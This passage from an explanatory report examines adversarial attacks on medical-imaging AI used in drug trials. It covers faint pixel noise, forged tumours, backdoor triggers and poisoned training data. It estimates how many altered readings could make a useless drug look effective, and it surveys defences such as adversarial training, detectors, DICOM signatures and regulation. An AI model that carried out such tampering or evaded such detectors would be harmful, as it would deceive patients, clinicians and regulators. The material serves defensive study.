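| Effective drug, one reading in five wrong in each arm | 94 | 76 | 1.8 |

Random errors will not split exactly evenly between the arms, but they favour neither arm on average, and the test already allows for chance imbalances. If a coin toss decided which arm each of the 19 false responders was in, all 19 would be in the treated arm about once in 524,000 trials.

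In the last row, the errors have hidden a real effect. When they are equally common in both arms,

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, a true difference of 15 points shrinks to 15 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 9 points. For a model that guesses by tossing a coin, the multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so no effect remains. The same happens with a model that always answers "no response", which has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

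*Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* gives a similar result for a planned trial of 2,512 patients, in which software would find the outcome in medical records. With perfect classification, the trial could reliably detect a difference as small as 5.4 points. With sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the smallest detectable difference rose but stayed under 10 points. A large trial can therefore tolerate a mediocre algorithm, though it needs more patients to detect the same difference. Trials that aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one are an exception, because an algorithm that hides differences makes the result the company wants more likely.

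An attacker often needs to change fewer than 19 readings. *Application of the Reverse Fragility Index* examined 167 trials without statistically significant results and counted how many patients' outcomes would have to change to make each result significant. The median was eight. Those trials measured many kinds of outcome, so the figure is only a rough guide to image-based endpoints.

### What the supporting reader would stop

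Chen and colleagues did not test altered images, but what an attack could achieve depends on the set-up. When AI is an independent reader, a false score caused by faint noise enters the average. When AI is a supporting reader, a false score can only cause or cancel a second human reading, which makes it very hard to produce 19 false responders. Neither set-up would stop a forged X-ray that deceives the radiologists, nor would using two human readers.

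Blinding makes it harder to target one arm, but checking a sample of the readings would add only a little protection. The FDA's 2018 guidance on imaging endpoints suggests that blinded outside readers verify a subset of computer-generated results. In the example, a random tenth of the 400 readings would include about two of the 19 altered ones, and those two would be hard to tell from ordinary disagreements.

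The FDA has since drafted an approach that fits the Novartis comparison. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) rates a model's risk by its influence on a decision and by how serious a wrong decision would be. An independent reader has more influence than a supporting one, so a company would have to supply stronger evidence for it. The draft doesn't cover cybersecurity but tells companies to consider it.

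Outsiders may find it hard to tell which role an algorithm played in a trial. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, asked two people and six language models to classify 15 trials from their public registry entries. The entries often left the order of human and AI judgements unclear. Agreement was among the lowest for trials in which a person decides first and then considers the algorithm's output, which is the arrangement closest to a supporting reader.

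## Which safeguards work: hardened models, detectors, signed images and legal duties

Using an algorithm only as a supporting reader limits the harm a false reading can do but does not prevent it. Developers have tried to prevent false readings by training models to resist altered images and adding programs that detect them. Hospitals and scanner makers could instead protect the image file so that any change made after the scan would show.

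### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *θ* stands for all the network's weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is the noise, whose values may not exceed the limit ε. The attacker solves the maximization problem inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization problem outside them. Madry and colleagues set out this view in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They describe the fast gradient sign method as a one-step attempt at the inner problem and PGD as a more thorough one.

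In practice, the developer alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run a few rounds of PGD on them to find noise that fools the network in its current state.
3. Keep the correct labels and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, usually with some clean images mixed in.
4. Take the next batch and compute new noise, because the weights have changed.

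This is expensive. With seven rounds of PGD, each altered image needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

In the single-layer model from the Harvard and MIT experiment, the sizes of the weights added up to about 251, so noise of 0.02 per pixel could push a healthy patient's score from −2.5 to +2.5. To keep the score below zero with the same noise, the training has to cut that total to under 125 without changing the score for the clean image. The model must therefore rely on a smaller number of strong signals instead of thousands of faint ones.

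Some of the faint signals may be real signs of disease. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studies this problem with a form of adversarial training that makes the trade-off adjustable:

loss = loss on the clean image + β · (change in the answer that the noise causes)

A larger β makes the answers steadier but gives less weight to accuracy on clean images.

### What it achieved on cancer images

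Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale tested adversarial training on three kinds of cancer image in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021; published in a journal in 2022). They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. For each set, they trained one convolutional network to tell cancer from non-cancer, then trained another on batches in which PGD had altered half the images. The table gives the networks' accuracy with noise limited to 0.002.

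| Model and test images | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, clean images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary model, PGD noise | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% |
| Adversarially trained model, PGD noise | 67.7% | 63.4% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy lost to very weak noise. The noise was limited to 0.002, which is about half a grey level out of 255 and a tenth of the limit in the Harvard and MIT experiment. Protection weakened as the noise grew. Training on stronger noise did not solve this, because beyond a certain strength the models stopped learning and did badly on both clean and altered images. The researchers also cite a study by Hirano and colleagues in which adversarial training generally failed to protect models that read skin images, retinal cross-sections and chest X-rays.

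The same study suggests a simpler precaution. The researchers measured how much noise it took to change the model's answer on each clean image, then removed the 20% of images whose answers changed most easily. This raised accuracy on the remaining set by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. A hospital could send the removed images to a radiologist. This would help with unaltered borderline images, but the team did not test whether it would pick out images that someone had altered.

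### The price in accuracy

Hardened models are still much less accurate than the best ordinary models on clean everyday photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two kinds on ImageNet. The hardened models classified between 50% and 84% of clean pictures correctly, while the best ordinary model reached 93.58%. Part of the gap remained between hardened and ordinary models of the same design.

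Medical results are more mixed, and the size of the training set seems to matter. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues at Aachen (2021) tested adversarial training on knee MRI scans, lung CT slices and 191,027 chest X-rays. It lowered the AUROC significantly on the two smaller collections and much less on the X-rays. The remaining gap in AUROC closed when the team gave the network separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers, for clean and altered images. This stopped the altered images from distorting the scaling of the clean ones.

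The weakness is that a hospital's program has no information on whether an image is clean or altered. The models gave accurate answers with the layers for clean images, but their resistance to noise appears to depend on the layers for altered ones. Even if the accuracy gap closes, one setting may therefore not be both accurate and robust. The models also did worse on pneumonia, which was present in 2.4% of the X-rays, and slightly worse on some diseases in 22,433 X-rays from another collection.

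The Aachen team found that hardening a model can also make its heat maps more useful, a benefit unrelated to attacks. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 2.69 for the hardened model with two sets of layers. Better maps could help a reviewer notice when a model relies on the wrong part of an image.

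### A model that judges CT image quality

CT scans expose patients to radiation, so hospitals look for the lowest dose that still gives a usable image. A model observer is a program that helps find that dose by measuring how well it can find faint objects in test scans. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked and then hardened a model observer trained on 30,000 images of a plastic test object containing small cylinders. People had marked where they saw a cylinder and how sure they were.

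Before adversarial training, the fast gradient method changed the model's confidence rating in up to 75% of images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error, succeeded in 52%. Adversarial training cut the Carlini-Wagner success rate to 7%, or to 13% when the team also trained the model to resist attacks on the cylinder's position. The model's ability to find the cylinders did not decline by a statistically significant amount.

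The fast gradient method still succeeded about 60% of the time at a noise limit of around 0.1, although it almost never succeeded below 0.01. The fall in attack success from 52% to 7% may also overstate the benefit of the defence. The attacker had full access to the model, and such attacks often succeed nearly every time against an unprotected network, so one that failed on half the images was probably not very strong. The team did not test PGD.

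Balli and colleagues' first attempt shows why step 4 above matters. They retrained the model on altered images made in advance to fool its previous version, and this gave no protection. Retraining worked only when the noise was computed afresh during training.

None of this helps against a forged tumour, which changes the correct label.

### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the diagnostic model as it is and tries to flag altered images before the model reads them. Altered medical images are easier to detect than altered everyday photographs, because noise that fools a medical network tends to push the network's internal values well outside their usual range.

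Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors on the same three kinds of cancer image, using both genuine images and copies altered with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. Two detectors were convolutional networks that took the whole image as input, and three were simpler classifiers that used features a network had extracted.

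The best detector, a ResNet-50 network, distinguished genuine images from PGD-altered ones with 100% accuracy on CT scans and mammograms and 90% on MRI, at a noise limit of 0.004. The random forest reached only 67% on mammograms, where guessing would give 50%. All the detectors did worse on fainter noise. The team argues that this matters less because faint noise does less damage, but in their earlier study a limit of 0.002 had already reduced the diagnostic models' accuracy to below 30% on all three kinds of image.

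They then compared detection with adversarial training on a test set in which half the images were altered. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

| Images | No protection | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammogram | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The columns are not quite comparable. The calculation left out images that the detector correctly flagged, though someone would still have to read them, whereas the hardened model had to diagnose every image. Using both methods was best only for CT. On MRI it was worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the detector also rejected genuine scans, which counted as errors.

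The table also gives some idea of how adversarial training affected accuracy on clean images, which the earlier study did not report. A model almost always does at least as well on clean images as on altered ones, so the hardened CT model almost certainly classified at least 75.8% of clean images correctly, about the same as the ordinary model's 75.4%. For mammograms, the same reasoning gives at least 66.6%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary model, so adversarial training could have lowered accuracy by up to 9.8 points.

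### A detector that adds random noise

In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska proposed a detector that needs no training. It relies on the fact that random noise barely changes a model's answer on a genuine image. An attacker's noise works only because its values are coordinated, so adding random noise to an altered image disrupts it, and the answer tends to return to what it was before the attack.

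The detector runs the model on the image, adds random noise, runs the model again and compares the two probabilities. It repeats this eight times and takes the median change. If that exceeds twice the standard deviation measured on clean images, it raises an alarm. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. An X-ray whose probability of pneumonia moves from 0.95 to 0.91 would pass, while a jump from 0.03 to 0.85 would trigger the alarm.

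The detector's reported accuracy of "up to 99.8%" is the best result among 36 combinations of three models, three image collections and four attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of altered images and raised a false alarm on 3.0% of genuine ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%.

These figures leave out images that the model misread before any attack, and attacks that failed to change the answer. With all cases included, detection was 86.1% in the one combination the paper examines this way. Missing a failed attack does no harm, so the true figure for dangerous images lies between the two. The averages may also be too high because the best strength of random noise differed between models, and the researchers seem to have chosen it on the same test images.

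Even a false alarm rate of 3% is a problem where tampering is rare. If 10 images in 10,000 were altered, the detector would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 300 genuine ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. It would be more useful in the example drug trial, where someone altered 19 of 400 readings with noise. It would flag about 18 altered images and 11 genuine ones, and most of the alarms would come from the treated arm.

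The paper's strongest claim is that nobody can adapt an attack to the detector, because an attack that survives random noise is hard to make, but it reports no attempt to make one. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) found that five published defences failed against an attacker who knew about them. Until someone tests the random-noise detector in a comparable way, its results apply only to attackers who do not know about it.

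Such tests may become cheaper. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written specification for four security tests. Two of the three agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their audits correctly, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively. The prediction models used tables of patient data, not images, and the agents did not have to invent an attack. A hospital could use agents this way for routine checks, but a pass would not show that a defence can withstand a determined attacker.

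### Hashes and signatures

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals focus on securing the network and signing images instead of relying on defences inside the model. Checking whether a file has changed does not require recognising the attack, so it works equally well against faint noise, a generated tumour and a pasted patch.

An image hash is a short code computed from the file. Changing one pixel by one shade produces a completely different code. But anyone who can alter an image can also compute a new hash and replace the old one, so a hash is useful only if a copy is somewhere the attacker cannot reach. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys:

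1. The scanner computes the hash of the new image.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds, and stores the result in the file as the signature.
3. Before a radiologist or an algorithm reads the image, the receiving computer computes the hash again from the file.
4. It decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, which anyone may have, and compares the two hashes.

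If they differ, someone or something has changed the file. Without the private key, an attacker cannot make a new signature that passes.

The medical image standard, DICOM, already allows for signed images. Its security part (DICOM, 2024) describes a creator signature, which lets a recipient verify that the pixels have not changed since the image file was created. This signature is optional. DICOM (2026) also describes an authorisation signature, with which a technician or doctor who approves an image confirms what they saw. Both signatures still permit two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Cryptographers have shown how to make two different files with the same hash under either function.

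Few hospitals seem able to use digital signatures. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins explains that manufacturers have not implemented most of DICOM's security features. Levy and colleagues note that some scanners can create signatures. Desjardins wants all manufacturers to add them, and receiving systems to check them and warn the user when one is missing. This warning is essential because an attacker can delete a signature, and where most images have none, a missing one arouses no suspicion.

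Many hospitals have not taken simpler precautions either. HIPAA Journal reports that a search found 3,627 DICOM servers exposed to the internet, many running software with known critical flaws.

### What a signature does not cover

A signature shows only that a file has not changed since the scanner signed it. A camera would still sign a photograph taken through an adversarial patch, and a scanner would still sign an image of the wrong patient or the wrong biopsy slide. An intruder who controls the scanner's workstation might also alter an image before the machine signs it, or use the signing key on a forgery. Signing closer to the sensor leaves fewer such opportunities.

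Legitimate processing also breaks a signature, so the check has to come just before the diagnostic software prepares the image for the model. After that, the image's protection depends on the security of the software. Removing patients' names for a drug trial would break a signature that covers them, but a signature that covers only the pixels would not show whether someone had attached the image to a different patient. A trial therefore needs a second signature, or a separate record that links each hash to a patient and a visit.

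Like records of a dataset's versions, signatures help against a dishonest researcher only if the scanners sign the images before the researcher receives them and someone else checks the signatures.

Watermarking software hides a faint pattern in an image's pixels that breaks when someone edits the image. Eichelberg and colleagues list watermarks and signatures among the available protections for image archives. The drawback for machine learning is that adding a watermark also changes the image. If only some hospitals used watermarks, and those hospitals had sicker patients, a network could learn the watermark just as it learns a machine's fingerprint.

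### Slee's objection

Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that clinics store a hash of each image at the moment of capture. Tom Slee, a writer on technology, replied that this would also stop doctors from correcting the model. His *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples with workarounds, which are inputs designed to correct a model's mistake.

Fraud and good judgement are opposites in a laboratory, where the researcher knows the correct answer. In a clinic, the correct answer for a single patient is often uncertain, and then no one can tell them apart from the image or the mathematics.

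Slee's evidence comes from other automated systems. Welfare caseworkers in Ontario learned to enter their clients' details so that the software's decisions matched what they thought the clients needed. American doctors reported feeling trapped between their duty to patients and insurers' rules on coverage. Slee argues that locking images would turn doctors into supervised data entry staff, and that people who call doctors the likely attackers are adopting the insurers' point of view.

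The objection is strongest where an insurer's algorithm decides whether a patient gets treatment, but it is weaker as an argument against signatures themselves. Most of the workarounds Slee describes involve forms and billing codes, and signing an image does not affect those. A doctor who disagrees with the algorithm can still say so openly, if the system can record an override and a person will consider it. Altering the pixels instead would corrupt the patient's record for the next doctor. A signature would also expose an insurer that altered a scan to hide mild disease.

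Drug trials leave less room for workarounds because they are meant to measure an average effect, which private corrections by well-meaning staff would distort. But a doctor might be tempted to nudge a patient's scan over the entry threshold so that the patient can try a new drug. Slee's concern also applies to rules such as the one for AIM-NASH, which keeps the algorithm's score when the pathologist differs by one point. The pathologist needs a way to object, which signing the slide image would not provide.

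### What the rules require

Slee reports that Finlayson and colleagues also advised regulators not to demand robustness too early, because they feared it would hold back innovation. Slee thought delaying would only hide the cost of governing these systems. Since then, the European Union has passed a law on the subject and the FDA has issued guidance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the EU's medical device rules. The Act originally required such products to comply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028.

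The article addresses attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it fits a hacker in the hospital network better than a drug company that alters images from its own trial. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, though it is debatable how far this exemption covers an algorithm that only reads trial images.

In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws and to list the software components they use. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, finalized in 2023 and revised in 2025, recommends that devices verify the integrity of incoming data, which would include checking a signature on an image. The guidance covers devices in general and does not address attacks specific to AI.

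The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, the FDA's term for inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats a manufacturer should consider. In another draft from the same month, on AI evidence in drug applications, the FDA asks companies to describe the data behind a model and show that the data are reliable, but this draft does not cover cybersecurity.

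| Rule | Status | Names poisoning? | Names adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law since 2024, with later dates for medical devices | Yes | Yes |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final, 2023, revised 2025 | No | No |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| FDA guidance on AI evidence for drugs | Draft, January 2025 | No | No |

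FDA guidance is not binding, even in its final form. A company can meet the agency's requirements in another way.

Older US regulations on electronic records require drug trials to keep time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted an entry. An audit trail should show that someone replaced an image inside the trial's own system, but if someone altered the file before uploading it, the trail would show only an ordinary upload.

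## Whether drug trials are where the risk is greatest

The table compares the attacks described so far, which would suit different people. Nobody has reported an attack on AIM-NASH, so its row describes what the tool's workflow would allow. The Novartis study tested bad models and involved no attacker.

| Case | Who might do it | Images changed | Access needed | Would a person notice? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
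| Faint noise (Harvard and MIT) | Clinic, insurer, drug company | Those the model is about to read | The image files, plus the model or a close substitute | Not the noise, but a doctor could see that the answer is wrong | A chosen diagnosis |
| Inserted or removed cancer (CT-GAN) | Intruder or hospital insider | The patient's own scan | The hospital network or archive | Rarely without a warning, and often not with one | A false diagnosis that the doctors share |
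| Backdoor (COVID-Net) | Supplier of a model, contributor of data | Part of the training set, then any image the attacker wants to control | The training data or the training itself | The square, if someone looks for it | Control over later answers |
| Enhancement (Yale) | Researcher or company with a weak model | The whole dataset | All the data, before anyone else has it | Untested; repeating the analysis gives the same result | A model that looks accurate |
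| One-point shift (AIM-NASH, hypothetical) | Trial insider | Slides from one arm | Slide files before upload, and the treatment codes | Perhaps, but the one-point rule keeps the algorithm's score | A drug that looks effective |
| Bad model (Novartis) | Nobody | None | None | Random scores yes, constant zeros hardly | None; the trial loses power |

In all five attacks the software processes the images as designed, so there is no programming error to correct. The attacker needs access to the images before the algorithm processes them, and many people in hospitals and research projects have that access as part of their jobs.

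Different checks would expose different cases. A doctor reading the image without seeing the algorithm's answer would catch an error caused by faint noise, but would usually mistake a well-made false tumour for a real one. Testing the algorithm on new images from another hospital would expose the Yale alteration but not a backdoor, because those images would not contain the trigger. A hash recorded at the scanner would expose noise and false tumours but not a false training label.

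### The argument for trials

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues described how a company could commit fraud in a drug trial. They cited an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval. In their example, a company tests a cancer drug and the FDA requires a deep learning system to measure the tumours on CT scans. By adding noise to the scans, the company could "effectively guarantee a positive trial result" on that measurement. Releasing the images publicly afterwards would not expose the fraud, since the scans would belong to the right patients and look normal.

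In a 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that a regulator might ask for matched images from before and after treatment, in which case a cheat would need to alter only the later ones. They thought some people would do it for the money, while others might "adjust" a borderline result for a product that could save lives. Possible attackers therefore include people who would never invent a patient.

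The money that depends on each scan is another reason to think the risk is greatest in trials. In the earlier example of a trial with 400 patients, 19 false readings made a useless drug look effective. If $1.67 billion in revenue depended on that result, each false reading would be worth about $88 million. This is an upper limit, because revenue is not profit and regulators consider more than one measurement, but no single scan in ordinary care is worth close to that much.

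The model also stays the same during a trial because regulators qualify one locked version of a tool such as AIM-NASH, so an attack that works at the start should still work at the end. The images are unusually uniform too. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that hospitals take medical images from standard positions and with standard exposure, so an attacker doesn't have to allow for changing light and angles as an attacker of a self-driving car would. Trials standardise their images further to make them comparable.

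Someone who alters fewer images has fewer chances of being caught. Suppose each altered image independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being noticed. Someone who alters 19 images in a trial would escape notice 98% of the time, while someone who alters 3,000 images for insurance claims would escape only 5% of the time. But trial images probably get more scrutiny than those in insurance claims. If each altered trial image had a 1 in 20 chance of being noticed, the person who altered 19 would escape only 38% of the time.

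Neither paper ranks trials above other settings. The *Science* article describes insurance claims as an area where algorithms have some of their most direct effects, and it presents trials as one of several settings where people may be tempted to cheat.

### Insurance claims and routine care

| | Drug trial | Insurance claims | Routine care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible gain | Over $1 billion from one result | One payment at a time | Seldom money, except through ransom |
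| Who has the images first | Hospitals, then a reading centre, sometimes the drug company | The clinic that wants the payment | Hospital staff |
| The model | Named and locked | The insurer's own choice, which it can change | A commercial product, which its maker can update |
| Images to change | Perhaps 20 | At least one for each claim | One for each patient targeted |
| Human reading | Usually by blinded experts | Software may decide before a doctor looks | Usually by the patient's doctors |

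An insurance cheat always knows which result the altered image should produce, an advantage that the table does not show. A clinic that wants payment for removing a mole needs the program to classify it as malignant. The clinic takes the photograph itself and needs no treatment codes or accomplice. It also learns from each refusal and can often try again.

Cheating is already common in medical billing. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that medical fraud of all kinds cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. It also describes a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Much of the manipulation is milder. The *Science* article reports that the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors treating obese patients not to bill under the code for metabolic syndrome, because insurers would probably refuse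 to pay, and to bill instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code is accurate, but the choice of codes affects whether the insurer pays. Finlayson and colleagues treat this as an informal version of an adversarial attack.

Insurers have also moved towards the automated decisions that the 2018 paper predicted. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65, that aims to cut wasteful procedures. An 83-year-old man in Seattle with a narrowed spinal canal was refused one part of his planned treatment three times, although his doctors sent more documentation. After the third refusal, he learned that an AI system had made the decision. Such refusals give doctors a motive to change the information they send, and they may not need an image to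 do it. The *Science* article shows how writing "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse" could turn a program's estimate of a patient's opioid risk from high to low.

In routine care, the motive is weaker but the equipment is more exposed. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 FDA-authorised devices that use machine learning. The researchers judged that an attacker could feed false data to 11 of them through known weaknesses in connected equipment. For MammoScreen, which looks for breast cancer, the weakness was in the image archive. For IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, it was in a retinal camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. The researchers identified these possible routes from published vulnerabilities and did not break into the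 devices.

IDx-DR matters more than most of the others because it can give a diagnosis without a clinician, so no doctor may be looking at the photograph when noise changes the answer. With most imaging software, a clinician also reads the image. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes chest X-ray tools as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists and sets out a plan to supply them to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The NHS takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. An attacker who wanted to cause widespread harm could reach far more patients there than in any trial, but would make little money.

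Weaknesses in hospitals also last a long time. The 2018 paper gives the example of hospital disease codes. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a version from 1978, although its replacement had existed since 1990. By contrast, a trial lasts a few years and can start with current software.

### What blinding takes away from the attacker

The 2018 scenario assumes that the company can choose which scans to alter. Blinding is meant to prevent this, but a distinctive side effect can reveal who is on the drug. The effect of partial knowledge can be calculated for the trial with 200 patients in each arm, 60 responders in each and a drug that does nothing. The attacker changes readings from "no response" to "response" in patients who seem to be on the drug, and is right about their treatment in a certain share of cases.

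| Share of guesses that are right | Readings to change | Responders on the drug | Responders on placebo | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 79 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Three in four | 40 | 90 | 70 | 2.0 |
| Six in ten | 100 | 120 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Half (no knowledge) | Any number | Equal on average | Equal on average | 0 |

Again, *z* has to exceed 1.96. An attacker who guesses patients' treatments correctly three times in four needs about twice as many images as one who has the treatment codes. An attacker who is right six times in ten needs about five times as many and raises the placebo response from 30% to 50%, which could look odd to anyone who knows the disease. These figures are averages, so some attackers would do better by chance and others would fail.

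Blinding gives no such protection in a single-arm trial. Every patient receives the drug, so the attacker doesn't have to guess who did, and every false responder raises the drug's response rate. Such trials are common enough in cancer research to make this a practical concern. *When the Data Doesn't Hold Up*, by the physician who blogs as anishkokamd, describes a trial in which the company Replimune gave its cancer treatment to 140 patients and judged it by the share who responded. In a trial of that size, 14 false responders would raise a 20% response rate to 30%.

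The FDA refused to approve Replimune's treatment in July 2025 and again later. According to the same account, the agency had recommended a randomised trial in 2021, partly because a single-arm study could not show how much each component contributed. The dispute was about the trial's design, and there is no suggestion that anyone altered a scan. But the FDA's reluctance to rely on single-arm trials also protects against tampering, because it pushes companies towards designs in which an attacker would have to know which treatment each patient received.

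### Central reading, audits and signatures

Central reading divides what an attacker needs among several organisations. Each hospital has its own patients' scans, the reading centre has all the scans but no treatment codes, and the company paying for the trial normally receives the readings instead of making them. If 400 patients attend 40 hospitals, each hospital has about ten, about five of them on the drug. In the example, three or four of those five would not have responded. A dishonest hospital could change the images of all these non-responders and still fall far short of 19.

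The scenario is therefore most feasible when these roles overlap, for example if the company runs the reading itself or passes the images from the hospitals to the reading centre. In a trial without central reading, staff at several hospitals would have to take part and keep it secret.

The hospital also keeps the original of each scan in its archive. With existing technology, an inspector could compare the original's pixels with those of the reading centre's copy and discover a change made after the image left the hospital, unless the attacker had access to both.

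Inspectors look at a good deal of trial data. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA's drug centre assessed clinical data for more than 150 marketing applications and investigated more than 900 complaints, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff. Companies also check their trial sites. FDA Law Blog's *When the Math Isn't Mathin'* (2026) describes a study in which a site's records showed that patients had taken the drug, but the tamper-evident seals on the returned kits were intact. The company found the discrepancy when it reviewed the site at the end of the study, and it excluded the site's data from its analysis.

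That check worked because a physical object contradicted the paperwork. An altered scan would conflict only with the original image, because the patient exists, attended the visit and took the drug, and the scan has the correct name and date. The routine audits that expose invented patients and unused medicine would miss it.

A doctor's signature is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because small errors can pass when the doctor only approves the algorithm's score. The rule for AIM-NASH lets one-point errors stand even when the pathologist disagrees. Faint noise has almost no effect when a doctor reads each image without the algorithm, as in most centrally read trials.

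### How people have cheated in trials

People can falsify trials by simpler methods than computing noise to corrupt images. An FDA letter of January 2026 concerns a Miami physician who had pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over a drug study. According to the letter, the physician did not obtain written consent from any of the 22 enrolled subjects and falsified data for subjects the physician knew had not taken part. The records showed assessments at three visits that never took place. The FDA proposed barring the physician from running further drug studies.

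This took no technical skill beyond filling in forms. It would also do little for the drug company. Hospitals and doctors are usually paid for each patient they enrol, so an investigator can profit from invented patients whatever the trial finds. If 22 of the 400 patients in the example were invented, with the same response rate in both arms, a true difference of 15 points between drug and placebo would shrink to about 14, making a good drug slightly harder to recognise. The attack that Finlayson and colleagues fear, by contrast, requires someone who wants the trial to produce a particular result.

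The FDA's *Applied Therapeutics, Inc* (2024), a warning letter to a company that had tested a drug in 47 people, describes a case closer to the company's own interests. A web-based system held assessment results for the trial's main endpoints. On 27 March 2024, two days after the FDA announced an inspection of one of the trial's sites, a company contractor deleted electronic data for all 47 subjects and the audit trails that would have shown any earlier changes.

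The company told the FDA that the contractor had acted without consulting it, and that it had recovered all but 11 tests from a backup. It also had paper and PDF copies of the scores. The FDA considered the response inadequate because it gave too little detail about how the company would prevent similar violations. The agency also remained concerned that it could not verify the deleted data. The letter does not accuse the company of inventing results, but it criticises the company for not reporting that a labelling error had left some patients on 80% of the planned dose for several months. According to the law firm Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025), the FDA's findings preceded a refusal to approve the drug and a shareholder lawsuit.

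The deletion shows a weakness in relying on image hashes or audit trails to protect a trial. A list of hashes made at the scanner is useful only if nobody deletes it. A contractor who answers to the drug company could delete it, so someone outside the company needs to keep a copy.

Neither of these cases involved scans. A closer parallel to submitting the wrong patient's scan comes from Raptim Research, a firm that tested generic drugs on samples of donated skin. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the FDA found that in four studies Raptim had knowingly reused one donor's samples and recorded them as another donor's in a different study. The agency rejected all of Raptim's laboratory data of this type, and drug companies that depended on it had to repeat the studies elsewhere. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that drug companies are responsible for the integrity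 of their study data, whoever produced it.

In a trial that used scans, a hospital could use the same trick by sending a scan from a patient who had improved in place of one from a patient who had not. A doctor reading it would correctly report an improvement. Comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones might expose the substitution, which is why Finlayson and colleagues thought a careful cheat would prefer to add noise to the real scan. But noise works only where the trial relies on an algorithm's reading instead of a doctor's, while a substituted scan can deceive both.

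Generated images make this kind of cheating even easier. Mickael Tordjman led the 2026 study in which radiologists struggled to recognise AI-made X-rays. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* quotes his warning that faked fractures could be used as evidence in lawsuits. A person seeking compensation for an injury would need only one convincing image and no knowledge of any diagnostic model.

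Most cheats today are unlikely to use adversarial noise because there are simpler methods, including inventing patients. But inventing patients leaves traces, such as sealed kits and people who can testify that they never attended. If inspectors get better at finding these traces, and if trials let algorithms score images with little human reading, altering real patients' scans will look more attractive.

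### The record of real attacks

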